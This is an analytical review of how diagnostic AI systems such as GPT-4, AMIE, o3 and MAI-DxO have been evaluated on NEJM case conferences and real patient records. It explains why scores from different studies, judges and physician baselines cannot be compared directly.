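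Holm's method is too strict for a curve of accuracy at every k from 1 to 10, because the ten results are far from independent. A hit at k = 3, for example, is also a hit at every larger k. The evaluator can instead randomly decide, for each case, whether to swap the two systems' whole lists, then find the largest gap between the curves at any k, and repeat this several thousand times. The real curves differ significantly if their largest gap exceeds 95% of the largest gaps from the swapped lists. This corrects for comparing the systems at ten values of k while accounting for the dependence between the results. If the evaluator chose one k before the test, that comparison needs no correction, and the evaluator can report the rest of the curve as description.

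## Comparing scores from different studies

A paired test needs results from both systems on the same cases, but most published scores come from separate studies. Each study has its own cases, list lengths, matching rule and judge, and a difference in any of these can change a score as much as a better system would.

The table below collects the main results on NEJM cases, including three tests that earlier sections did not cover. In 2008, Mark Graber and Ashlei Mathew ran the diagnosis generator Isabel on 50 internal medicine case records and checked whether its list of 30 diagnoses included the correct one. *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the 70 conferences that Kanjee and colleagues had used for GPT-4, and then on 22 newer ones. *DeepSeek-R1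 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* (Chan, Xu and Lv, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on 100 conferences.

| System and year | Study | Cases | Entries counted | Matching rule and judge | First | In list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *History: diagnosis generators* | | | | | | |
| Isabel, 2008 | Graber and Mathew | 50 case records | 30 | Diagnosis in list | – | 74% or 96% |
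| Isabel, 2022 | Fritz and colleagues | 50 case reports | 10 | Useful or not | – | 68% |
| Memem7, 2022 | Fritz and colleagues | Same 50 | No limit | Useful or not | – | 56% |
| Isabel Pro, 2024 | Bridges | 165 from NEJM, 36 unpublished | 10 | Case's consensus diagnosis | – | 65% |
| *History: earlier language models* | | | | | | |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Kanjee and colleagues | 70, from 2021–2022 | All (average 9) | Exact; physicians | 39% | 64% |
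| ChatGPT-4, 2024 | Bridges | Same 201 as Isabel Pro | 10 | Case's consensus diagnosis | – | 69% |
| AMIE, 2025 | McDuff and colleagues | 302, from 2013–2023 | 10 | Any match; specialists and a language model | 29% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2025 | Buckley and colleagues | Same 70 as GPT-4 | All | Exact; physicians | 41% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2025 | Buckley and colleagues | 22, from January–July 2024 | All | Exact; physicians | 45% | 73% |
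| *Reasoning models* | | | | | | |
| o1-preview, 2024 | Brodeur and colleagues | 143, from 2021–2024 | All | Exact; physicians | 52% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Chan and colleagues | 100, from August 2022–January 2025 | All (average 12) | Exact; the researchers | 35% | 48% |
| o3, 2025 | Buckley and colleagues (CPC-Bench) | 377, from 2015–2025 | 10 | Final diagnosis; GPT-4.1 | 60% | 84% |
| GPT-5, 2026 | Lopez and colleagues | 61, from 2024–2026 | All | Average of 20 runs | about 58% | 82.5% |

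The rows marked as history mainly record what earlier systems could do. The reasoning models also have successors, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### Comparisons the table doesn't support

The oldest row in the table has the highest score, 96%. Isabel got that score when an investigator typed in three to six key findings from each case. The investigator already knew the diagnosis, which makes it much easier to pick the findings that matter. When Graber and Mathew pasted in the whole case history instead, Isabel's score fell to 74%. Even for that score, a diagnosis counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first 30 entries, three times as many as most later tests allow.

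Kanjee and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's 64% "compares favorably" with existing diagnosis generators, which they put at 58% to 68%, citing Fritz and colleagues. But 64% is within that range and below Isabel's 68%. The studies also used different cases and matching rules. Kanjee and colleagues describe the generators' measure as rating each result either useful or not useful. If very close diagnoses count as well as exact ones, GPT-4's score rises to 73%. GPT-4 is therefore four points behind Isabel or five points ahead, depending on the rule, and the difference in cases could change the result again. The comparison by Bridges is better evidence because it tested both systems on the same 201 cases, but ChatGPT-4's lead there is too small to show that either is better.

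Numbers can also change when one study quotes another. Fritz and colleagues counted 28 hits in 50 for Memem7, which is 56%, not 58%. Kanjee and colleagues report that GPT-4's first suggestion was right in 27 of 70 cases, while Buckley and colleagues give 26 for the same lists. The kappa for agreement between the physicians who scored those lists is 0.57 in one paper and 0.39 in the other. Kanjee and colleagues also compare GPT-4's average Bond score of 4.2 with 3.8 for an earlier generator, but the 2012 comparison they cite gives 3.45 for its two best programs. The 3.8 may cover only some of the 20 cases in that comparison. These differences are small, but a reader who needs a precise figure should take it from the original study.

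Chan and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 listed the final diagnosis significantly less often than GPT-4 (48% against 64%, p = 0.036). Differences in cases and judges are a more likely explanation than DeepSeek-R1's longer lists, which they suggest as a possible cause. Extra entries can only add hits. Their 100 conferences overlap with the 70 used to test GPT-4 only in the last months of 2022, and different people did the scoring.

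The Bond scores suggest that these judges were stricter about what counts as exact. The two models had the same average score, 4.2. If every list with the final diagnosis scored 5, DeepSeek-R1's other lists averaged about 3.5 and GPT-4's about 2.8. DeepSeek-R1 therefore had many more near misses. The physicians who scored GPT-4 might have accepted some of them as exact.

Brodeur and colleagues include a bar chart of diagnostic systems' scores on NEJM conferences from 2012 to 2024, ending with o1-preview. They took the older results from earlier publications, and they write in the methods section that the sets of cases "are not the same". The chart's caption in the preprint doesn't mention this, so a reader who sees only the chart could think all the systems were tested on the same cases. Of these systems, they compared only GPT-4 and o1-preview on the same cases.

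GPT-5's lower score in the newest row of the table doesn't mean that it is worse than o3, because the two studies used different cases and scored them differently. Lopez and colleagues also removed the cases that a clinician considered unsolvable, which raises the score, and Buckley and colleagues did not. GPT-5's results also depend on its reasoning setting. It listed the final diagnosis 75.5% of the time with no reasoning and about 82.5% with medium or high reasoning. It ranked the diagnosis first 43.9% of the time at the minimal setting and 58.0% at the low setting.

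The dates of the cases matter too. Buckley and colleagues ran o3 and GPT-4o on 5,673 conferences going back to 1923. o3 scored 74% on cases from the 1940s, 85% on those from the 1970s and 87% on those from the 2000s and 2010s. GPT-4o scored 64%, 73% and 70% on the same groups. The gap between the same two models was 10 points on the 1940s cases and 17 points on the cases from the 2000s and 2010s.

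### How much one model's score varies between studies

Several models appear in more than one study, which gives a rough measure of how much the same model's score can vary between studies. These differences must come from the cases, the prompt, the list of diagnoses, the judge or chance.

| Model and measure | Scores in different studies | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ranked first | 39% (Kanjee and colleagues), 22% (*Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*) | 17 points |
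| o3, ranked first | 60% (CPC-Bench), 43% (*MedCaseReasoning*, one attempt) | 17 points |
| DeepSeek-R1, ranked first | 35% (Chan and colleagues), 27% (*MedCaseReasoning*, one attempt) | 8 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B, in list | 70% (Buckley and colleagues, 70 cases), 58% (CPC-Bench) | 12 points |
| GPT-4, in list | 64% (Kanjee and colleagues), 68% (*Evaluation of large language models*), 69% (Bridges) | 5 points |
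| GPT-3.5, in list | 42.5% (Tenner and colleagues), 44% (CPC-Bench), 48% (*Evaluation of large language models*) | 5.5 points |

The o3 result is the most striking because each test used more than 300 conferences, so chance would rarely produce a gap above 8 points. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu and colleagues asked for a single final diagnosis, while in CPC-Bench the model ranked ten diagnoses. The two studies also used different judging procedures.

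When a correct diagnosis counts anywhere in the list, the scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agree surprisingly well across studies. Some of this agreement is probably luck, since the lists ranged from about 7 entries to 30 and a long list can offset strict judging.

The gap between Llama's two scores is harder to attribute to chance. Physicians judged Llama right on 65 of 92 conferences (71%), nearly all of which should also be in CPC-Bench. To score 58% on all 377 cases by the same standard, Llama would have to be right on only about 54% of the others. Those cases might be that much harder, but it is more likely that GPT-4.1 judged more strictly than the physicians or that the prompt worked less well.

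As a rule of thumb, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points between two studies is weak evidence that either system is better. For top-1 accuracy, even a 17-point gap can come from differences between the studies rather than the systems.

### Rescoring GPT-4 and AMIE with one judge

In published results, GPT-4 listed the diagnosis in 64% of cases and ranked it first in 39%, compared with 59% and 29% for AMIE. McDuff and colleagues couldn't compare these figures directly because different people had scored the two systems, so they had a language model score both systems' lists for the 70 conferences that Kanjee and colleagues had used.

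GPT-4 kept only a marginal lead at k = 1, and AMIE was ahead at every larger k. A reader comparing the published figures would therefore have picked the less accurate system at k = 10.

McDuff and colleagues found similar trends with all three judges (Med-PaLM 2, GPT-4 and AMIE itself). AMIE and Med-PaLM 2 both build on Google's PaLM 2, so they might give higher scores to answers worded like their own. GPT-4 isn't built on PaLM 2, so its scores shouldn't have that bias towards AMIE. List length can't explain AMIE's lead over GPT-4 either, since GPT-4's lists averaged nine entries and AMIE was already ahead at k = 3.

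The shaded bands on the published curves show only the variation over ten trials and leave out the uncertainty from having just 70 cases. The rescored estimates also differed from those of Kanjee and colleagues for the same cases. So scoring both systems with one judge can show which is ahead, but not what score the physicians who scored GPT-4 would give either system.

### What pooling many studies can give

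Combining more studies doesn't remove these differences. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 36 articles on 11 diagnosis generators. Across 38 results, the programs' lists contained the correct diagnosis 70% of the time on average (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), but individual results ranged from 25% to 98%.

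Reviewers measure this kind of disagreement with a statistic called I². It starts from Q, which adds up the squared distances of the results from their weighted average, each measured in standard errors. If only chance separated the 38 results, Q would be about 37, one less than their number. It was 1,414, so

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - 37}{Q} = \frac{1414 - 37}{1414} \approx 97\%$$

About 97% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the studies, such as their programs, users, cases and scoring rules. The narrow confidence interval applies only to the average score. Judging by the spread of the results, another generator could plausibly score from about 26% to 100% in a new study.

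Riches and colleagues avoid the word "accuracy" for these rates because the lists had no fixed length. Isabel listed an average of 13 diagnoses per case in one test, and an older program, QMR, listed 48.5 in another. Programs also followed different rules for cutting their lists. Even with k fixed at 10, the rates varied widely, with the correct diagnosis listed in 44%, 51%, 68% and 78% of cases. The two lowest figures came from a test with 25 emergency cases, and the highest from one with 217.

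Pooling can also create a ranking that a direct comparison doesn't support. Riches and colleagues found a pooled average of 89% for Isabel and 68% for DXplain, but the two tied for first place when Bond and colleagues ran them on the same 20 cases. Much of Isabel's 21-point lead probably comes from easier cases or looser scoring, since several of its tests used children's cases and DXplain's did not.

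A pooled average describes what evaluators have typically found, and the spread around it is a reason not to rely on any single result. To rank systems, a reviewer would need to pool the differences each study measured between systems on the same cases, so that the systems being compared share the same cases and judge.

### How much of the rise from 2023 to 2025 is real

GPT-4 listed the final diagnosis in 64% of cases in 2023, and o3 did so in 84% in 2025. That 20-point rise is only slightly larger than the largest spread for a single model in the table above. The top-1 scores are weaker evidence of improvement. They rose by 21 points, from 39% to 60%, but the rise would be only 4 points if we used o3's 43% from *MedCaseReasoning* instead.

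CPC-Bench offers a better test, because every model had the same 377 conferences, ten entries and the same judge.

| Model | In the first ten | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84% | 80% to 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 74% to 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 64% to 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58% | 53% to 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 39% to 49% |

(The interval for GPT-3.5 is calculated from its score.) o3 was 40 points ahead of GPT-3.5 and 26 ahead of Llama. Llama's results also allow an indirect comparison between o3 and GPT-4. On the 70 conferences that both models diagnosed, Llama was right in 49 cases and GPT-4 in 45 (p = 0.35), and the same small group of Boston physicians did the scoring. Even if GPT-4 were 6 points better than Llama instead of 6 points worse, o3 would still be about 20 points ahead of GPT-4. o1-preview also beat GPT-4 on those 70 cases, by 16 points, counting exact and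 very close diagnoses.

Leakage is the main reason for doubt, because newer models have later training cutoffs and could have seen more of the cases. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before most of the 70 conferences it was tested on were published, but all 70 were published before o1-preview's cutoff. On cases published after their own cutoffs, o1-preview found the diagnosis in 25 of 34 and Llama in 16 of 22, about 73% each. That is 9 points above GPT-4's score, but the 95% interval for o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 runs from about −9 to +28 points. These cases alone can't show that o1-preview is better than GPT-4 or Llama.

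Leakage is a less convincing explanation for o3's lead over Llama in CPC-Bench. Llama's pretraining data ran to December 2023 and o3's to May 2024, so both could have seen most of the 377 cases. For leakage to explain the 26-point gap, o3 would have to have memorized about a hundred diagnoses that Llama had not. So the rise from 2023 to 2025 is probably real, though it could be anywhere from about 15 to 30 points.

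Most rankings of neighbouring systems are much less secure. The data aren't enough to tell whether GPT-4 is better than Llama or Isabel Pro, or whether GPT-5 is better than o3. GPT-5 led Gemini 3 Pro by about two cases out of the 61 that Lopez and colleagues used. The 6-point gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in CPC-Bench, about 23 cases, is better supported. It would be significant by McNemar's test even if the models disagreed on 31% of the cases (p of about 0.04). But this assumes that GPT-4.1 judged both models' lists equally well.

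Buckley and colleagues also run a public leaderboard for CPC-Bench, where researchers can submit new models. The leaderboard removes most of the problems in this section, provided that the judge stays the same or the older lists are rescored when the judge changes. However, the set of cases is fixed and the newest is from February 2025, so a model with a later training cutoff could have seen all 377 answers. Its score would then not be directly comparable with o3's.

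## Comparing with physicians and applying the result to real patients

Anything that can distort a comparison between two systems can also distort a comparison between a system and physicians. Comparing with physicians is also harder because their scores depend on who they are, what they are allowed to look up and how long they spend on each case.

### Twenty internists and AMIE on the same 302 cases

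For *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff and colleagues recruited 20 US internists with a median of nine years' experience and grouped them into ten pairs. Each pair took about 30 of the 302 conferences, and both members read every case. Each physician first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses from the case alone. For each case, one randomly chosen member of the pair then revised their list with AMIE's help, while the other used search engines and medical references. The physicians with AMIE could also use other tools, but did so in fewer than 5% of cases.

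A specialist who had the full published case then rated five lists for it: two unaided, two revised and AMIE's own. The specialists did not know that some lists might come from a program.

| Who wrote the list | Final diagnosis first | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

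AMIE's lead in top-10 accuracy was about 25 points over internists working from memory, but about 15 over physicians who could search ordinary reference tools. The second comparison is closer to practice, because few doctors would rely on memory for patients like these.

The comparison between the two kinds of help is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to use such a system. Top-10 accuracy was about 7 points higher for physicians with AMIE than for physicians with search (p = 0.03). The published test statistic, 4.75, implies that in 102 cases exactly one of the two revised lists included the diagnosis. It was the AMIE list in 62 of those cases and the search list in 40. The test treats the cases as independent, but each physician read about 30 of them, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. Top-1 accuracy was almost the same with either kind of help,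 so nearly all of AMIE's advantage was in diagnoses listed below first place.

The physicians who went on to use AMIE also started from a lower score. McDuff and colleagues report that 73 lists gained the diagnosis after AMIE's help and 11 lost it, while 37 gained it after search and 12 lost it. The final scores imply that the AMIE group began with the diagnosis in 94 cases (31.1%) and the search group in 109 (36.1%). AMIE therefore added a net 62 cases and search a net 25, a difference of 12 percentage points, while the final scores differ by 7. The starting gap is small enough to be due to chance, so the true benefit over search is probably around 7 to 12 points.

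The paper's abstract obscures this. It gives 36.1% as the score of physicians without AMIE, next to a test statistic of 45.7. That statistic comes from the AMIE group, because

$$\frac{(73-11)^2}{73+11} \approx 45.8$$

but 36.1% is the search group's starting score. The physicians who used AMIE actually improved from 31% to 52%.

### Why physicians with AMIE scored below AMIE alone

The physicians with AMIE could see its suggestions, but they listed the diagnosis less often than AMIE did alone, by about 7 percentage points over the 302 cases. The interface prompted them to first ask for the ten most likely diagnoses, so a physician who copied AMIE's answer would probably have scored close to its 59%. The physicians had also seen the images and tables, which AMIE had not.

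In interviews, five of the physicians helped explain the gap. They tended to stick to the list they had written before seeing AMIE's. They also discarded suggestions that seemed wrong, and some noticed that their own follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions the evidence didn't support. The two-stage design probably made them more likely to stick to their initial list, because everyone had to commit to one before getting help.

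Top-10 accuracy gives no credit for removing unlikely diseases, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why physicians using AMIE scored lower than AMIE alone. Specialists also rated AMIE's own lists as more appropriate on average (4.34 out of 5) than the shorter lists from physicians with AMIE (4.06), and they rated lists from physicians with search lower still (3.80). So the physicians' editing seems to have removed good suggestions along with bad ones.

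A smaller study shows a similar pattern. Brodeur and colleagues reuse its results as a comparison for o1-preview on the six unpublished cases. GPT-4 alone earned a median of 92% of the available points, compared with 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for physicians with conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped those physicians, whereas AMIE did help the physicians in McDuff and colleagues' study. We can't tell why the results differ from six cases and a different scoring system, but a system's score when working alone is a poor guide to what a physician using it will achieve.

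### Which physicians, and what they may consult

The physicians in McDuff and colleagues' baseline were internists, but the cases come from many fields. Without assistance, the internists listed the correct diagnosis in 34.6% of the internal medicine cases and 22.7% of the 33 paediatric ones. Paediatricians would presumably have done better on the paediatric cases.

The published discussants set a much higher standard. On the 1969 conferences used to test INTERNIST-1, they got 35 of 43 diagnoses right. They have time to prepare, and a conference can invite someone whose field suits the case. Almost nobody has measured their top-k accuracy in recent conferences, partly because discussants write an essay rather than a ranked list.

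Buckley and colleagues had five internists read pairs of discussions for 31 cases, one by the published discussant and one by CaBot, without telling them which was which. The internists identified the author correctly in only 16 of 62 attempts (26%). Random guessing would be right about half the time, so they probably noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. On the 44 discussions they also rated for quality, they gave CaBot higher marks than the discussants for the differential, its justification, the citations and how engaging it was. These ratings measure how convincing internists find a discussion, not whether its diagnosis is right.

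### Microsoft's step-by-step test

The lowest recent physician baseline comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 conferences from 2017 to 2025 into interactive cases. The solver, either a physician or a program, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a single diagnosis. CPC-Bench also releases cases in stages, but there the evaluator decides what information comes next.

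A language model that has the whole case file answers each request. If the published case doesn't mention a test, the model invents a result that fits the patient, because the solver could infer from "not available" that the test wouldn't help. Physicians reviewed 508 of these answers and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Another language model grades the solver's final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the solver named the core disease but missed a secondary detail.

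The result is therefore closest to top-1 accuracy with very close answers counted as correct, except that the solver can order the test that settles the diagnosis, which can make the task easier. With a plain prompt, o3 scored 78.6% here, compared with a top-1 accuracy of 60% on CPC-Bench, where it had the whole presentation but could not ask for a biopsy. The looser matching rule probably explains some of the difference too.

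Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps the list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading candidate, and a third objects to expensive tests. Running on o3, the system scored between 79.9% and 85.5%, depending mainly on how much it could spend on tests.

The 21 physicians practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They got 19.9% of the 56 newest cases right on average, and the best of them got 41%. Nori and colleagues ran the systems on all 304 cases, but the systems tended to do better on the newest 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap between the systems and the physicians.

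Several features of the test kept the physicians' score low. Nori and colleagues asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, and the physicians spent under 12 minutes on each. They also could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. This rule was reasonable because the journal's cases are online and a search could return the answer, but it also took away tools that doctors normally use.

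*Science* published a later version of the study on October 22, 2026, with a second physician baseline. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports new scores of 83% for MAI-DxO, 22% for physicians without references and 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and internet search. Access to references raised physicians' scores by 14 points here and 11 in the AMIE study, which is reasonably good agreement for two such different tests.

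| Physicians | Allowed to consult | What counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 internists, McDuff and colleagues | Nothing | Diagnosis in a list of up to ten | 33.6% |
| The same 20 | Search and references | Diagnosis in a list of up to ten | 44.5% |
| 21 generalists, Nori and colleagues | Nothing outside the test | One final answer | 19.9% |
| Generalists in the *Science* version | Nothing outside the test | One final answer | 22% |
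| Generalists in the *Science* version | Textbooks and internet search | One final answer | 36% |

The reported advantage also depends on the choice of baseline. The article by 박 puts MAI-DxO at up to 3.7 times as accurate as physicians, using the 22% baseline. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate, which fits the 36% baseline. Neither figure compares MAI-DxO with specialists, and 박 reports the criticism that hospitals would send patients like these to a specialist or a team. In their first report, Nori and colleagues also ask whether the right comparison is an individual physician or a whole hospital team. A family doctor's job with such a patient is mostly to suspect something serious and refer, and the test gives no credit for a good referral.

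Much of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the model inside it. In the first report, the version with no spending limit raised o3's score only from 78.6% to 81.9%, though it cut the average cost of tests per case from $7,850 to $4,735. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that most of the improvement in the published data also came from better underlying models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results.

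### Setting o3's 84% beside the physicians' 45%

The 39-point gap between o3's top-10 accuracy of 84% on CPC-Bench and the 44.5% that physicians reached with search does not measure o3's lead over physicians, even though both figures come from cases in the same journal series.

The two studies used different cases, judges and text. The physicians read the history of the illness with the admission scans and laboratory results, while o3 read the whole "Presentation of Case" section, the later part of which raised its score by almost 30 points. Physicians using search listed a median of seven diagnoses, while o3 listed ten. Any of these differences could shift the gap by several points, and the fuller text and longer list favour o3.

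Scores for a single model have differed by up to 17 points between studies, less than half of the 39-point gap between o3 and the internists. So o3 would probably still beat these internists if both had the same text and the same judge, but the margin is unknown. Buckley and colleagues list the lack of a large human baseline for several CPC-Bench tasks as a limitation. A better test would give physicians and o3 the same few dozen new cases, ask both for exactly ten diagnoses, and hide the source of each list from the judge.

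### What the case records leave out

Even a fair comparison on conference cases would not show how well a system does with ordinary patients. Every conference case has a diagnosis, so the series leaves out patients whose illness was never explained. Nori and colleagues point out that it also contains no healthy people or patients with harmless complaints, so they could not measure false positives. A system could diagnose a rare disease in every ordinary patient with a headache without lowering its score on these cases.

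Doctors also don't have a text like this when a patient arrives. McDuff and colleagues note that it would be hard to write such a concise and complete account that early.

The emergency records from Boston and the referral letters to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network are closer to clinical practice because nobody had edited them for a journal.

### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues asked two attending internists to diagnose the 79 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess from the same records that o1 received. Two other internists scored all the lists blind, counting a Bond score of 4 or 5 as a hit.

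| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The *Science* version includes 76 patients. According to epocrates, o1 again scored higher than the physicians at triage, at 67.1% compared with 50.0% to 55.3%.

o1 was ahead at every point, but its lead over the better physician was only nine patients at triage and three at admission. If the two disagreed on 31% of patients, as DXplain and ChatGPT-4 did on their 36 cases, a test with 79 patients would need a gap of about 17 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The lead over Physician 1 never exceeds 12. After triage, the two physicians differed from each other by more than o1 differed from the better one, so a different pair of internists could have changed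 the result noticeably.

The records also contain the opinions of the staff who treated the patients. The triage data include a presumptive diagnosis, the emergency notes include the doctor's reasoning, and the admission notes include an assessment and plan. A model can score well at admission partly by repeating what the hospital's doctors already concluded. The two physicians had the same advantage, so this doesn't bias the comparison much, but it means 79.7% is not the accuracy of an independent diagnosis.

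The sample was also not typical of an emergency department, because it included only patients admitted to general medicine or intensive care and left out everyone who went home.

Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the result held up with the messy data of a working emergency department. Others objected to how the publicity described the task. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but said that it tested second opinions on paper, not real-time decisions or patient management. Brodeur and colleagues similarly write in their preprint that emergency doctors mainly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and that they can often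 do this well without the exact diagnosis.

### Letters about patients whom nobody could diagnose

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network takes patients whose cases are very different from those in ordinary care. CaBot scored 63.9% on the 72 referral letters, but its accuracy was much lower when the doctor had not mentioned the eventual diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues report that this was true of 26 letters, and that CaBot named the diagnosis for eight of those patients, or 30.8%. (These are not the same 26 patients whom the network evaluated and diagnosed.) By subtraction, CaBot named the diagnosis for 38 of the other 46, or 82.6%.

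| | Letter mentions the diagnosis (46) | Letter does not mention it (26) |
|---|---|---|
| CaBot named the specific disease or gene | 38 (83%) | 8 (31%) |
| CaBot ranked it first | 29 (63%) | 6 (23%) |

Most of CaBot's successes were therefore on letters in which a doctor had already written down the right answer, perhaps as one of several possibilities or as a gene of uncertain importance. Picking it out is still useful, since the doctors had not settled on it. But thinking of a disease that nobody had considered is a different skill, and 31% is the better estimate of how often CaBot can do that.

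The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for eight of 26 runs from 17% to 50%. Even a 17% success rate would be valuable for patients who have already had extensive testing, if doctors could tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones. No physicians read the same letters for comparison, so a specialist in rare diseases might have done better than CaBot or much worse.

### Stress test or puzzle

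On one view, published case records are a fair but demanding test of diagnostic systems. They are harder than most cases a doctor sees, their diagnoses are unusually certain, and a system that can recognize an obscure infection from a long history should have little trouble with pneumonia. If this is right, systems that outperform physicians on these cases should also outperform them on ordinary patients.

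The emergency results support the direction of this finding. On real records, o1 did better than both internists. It also did better than the older GPT-4o, which matches the advantage of OpenAI's reasoning models on the conferences. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on a second set of cases, drawn from the emergency visit database MIMIC-IV-ED. The system scored 80% and physicians 47%, according to 박.

The size of the lead carries over less well. MAI-DxO's score hardly changed between the journal cases and the emergency cases (83% and 80%), but the physicians went from 36%, even with references, to 47%. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the two physicians reached 68% and 76% by the time of admission, and o1 was only a few points ahead of the better one. These studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the pattern makes sense because physicians do much better on diseases they have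 met before, and conference cases take away that advantage. A gap measured on conference cases therefore probably overstates the gap in ordinary care.

The opposing view is that the conferences are puzzles, written so that a clever reader can solve them, and that they reveal little about looking after patients. McDuff and colleagues come close to this view when they write that performance on CPCs "in no way reflects a broader measure of competence in a physician's duties". allenlimd's letter to *Science*, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, quotes the commentary published with Brodeur and colleagues' paper: "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor".

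CaBot's referral letters are the best evidence for this view, because its score fell from 83% to 31% when the text no longer contained the answer. A conference presentation doesn't usually name the diagnosis, but the choice of findings can hint at it. The step-by-step test is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, because o3 got 78.6% right even though it started from a few sentences and had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. But a model that had read the solved case gave the replies, so they were cleaner than a frightened or confused patient's answers.

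More accuracy scores can't settle either view, since none of these studies measured whether patients fared better. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about MAI-DxO's simulated cases. Microsoft has now partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess to study the system with real patients in the emergency department and the hospital. To show whether the system helps patients, that study would need to compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't, and record missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and harm as well as whether the right disease appeared on a list.
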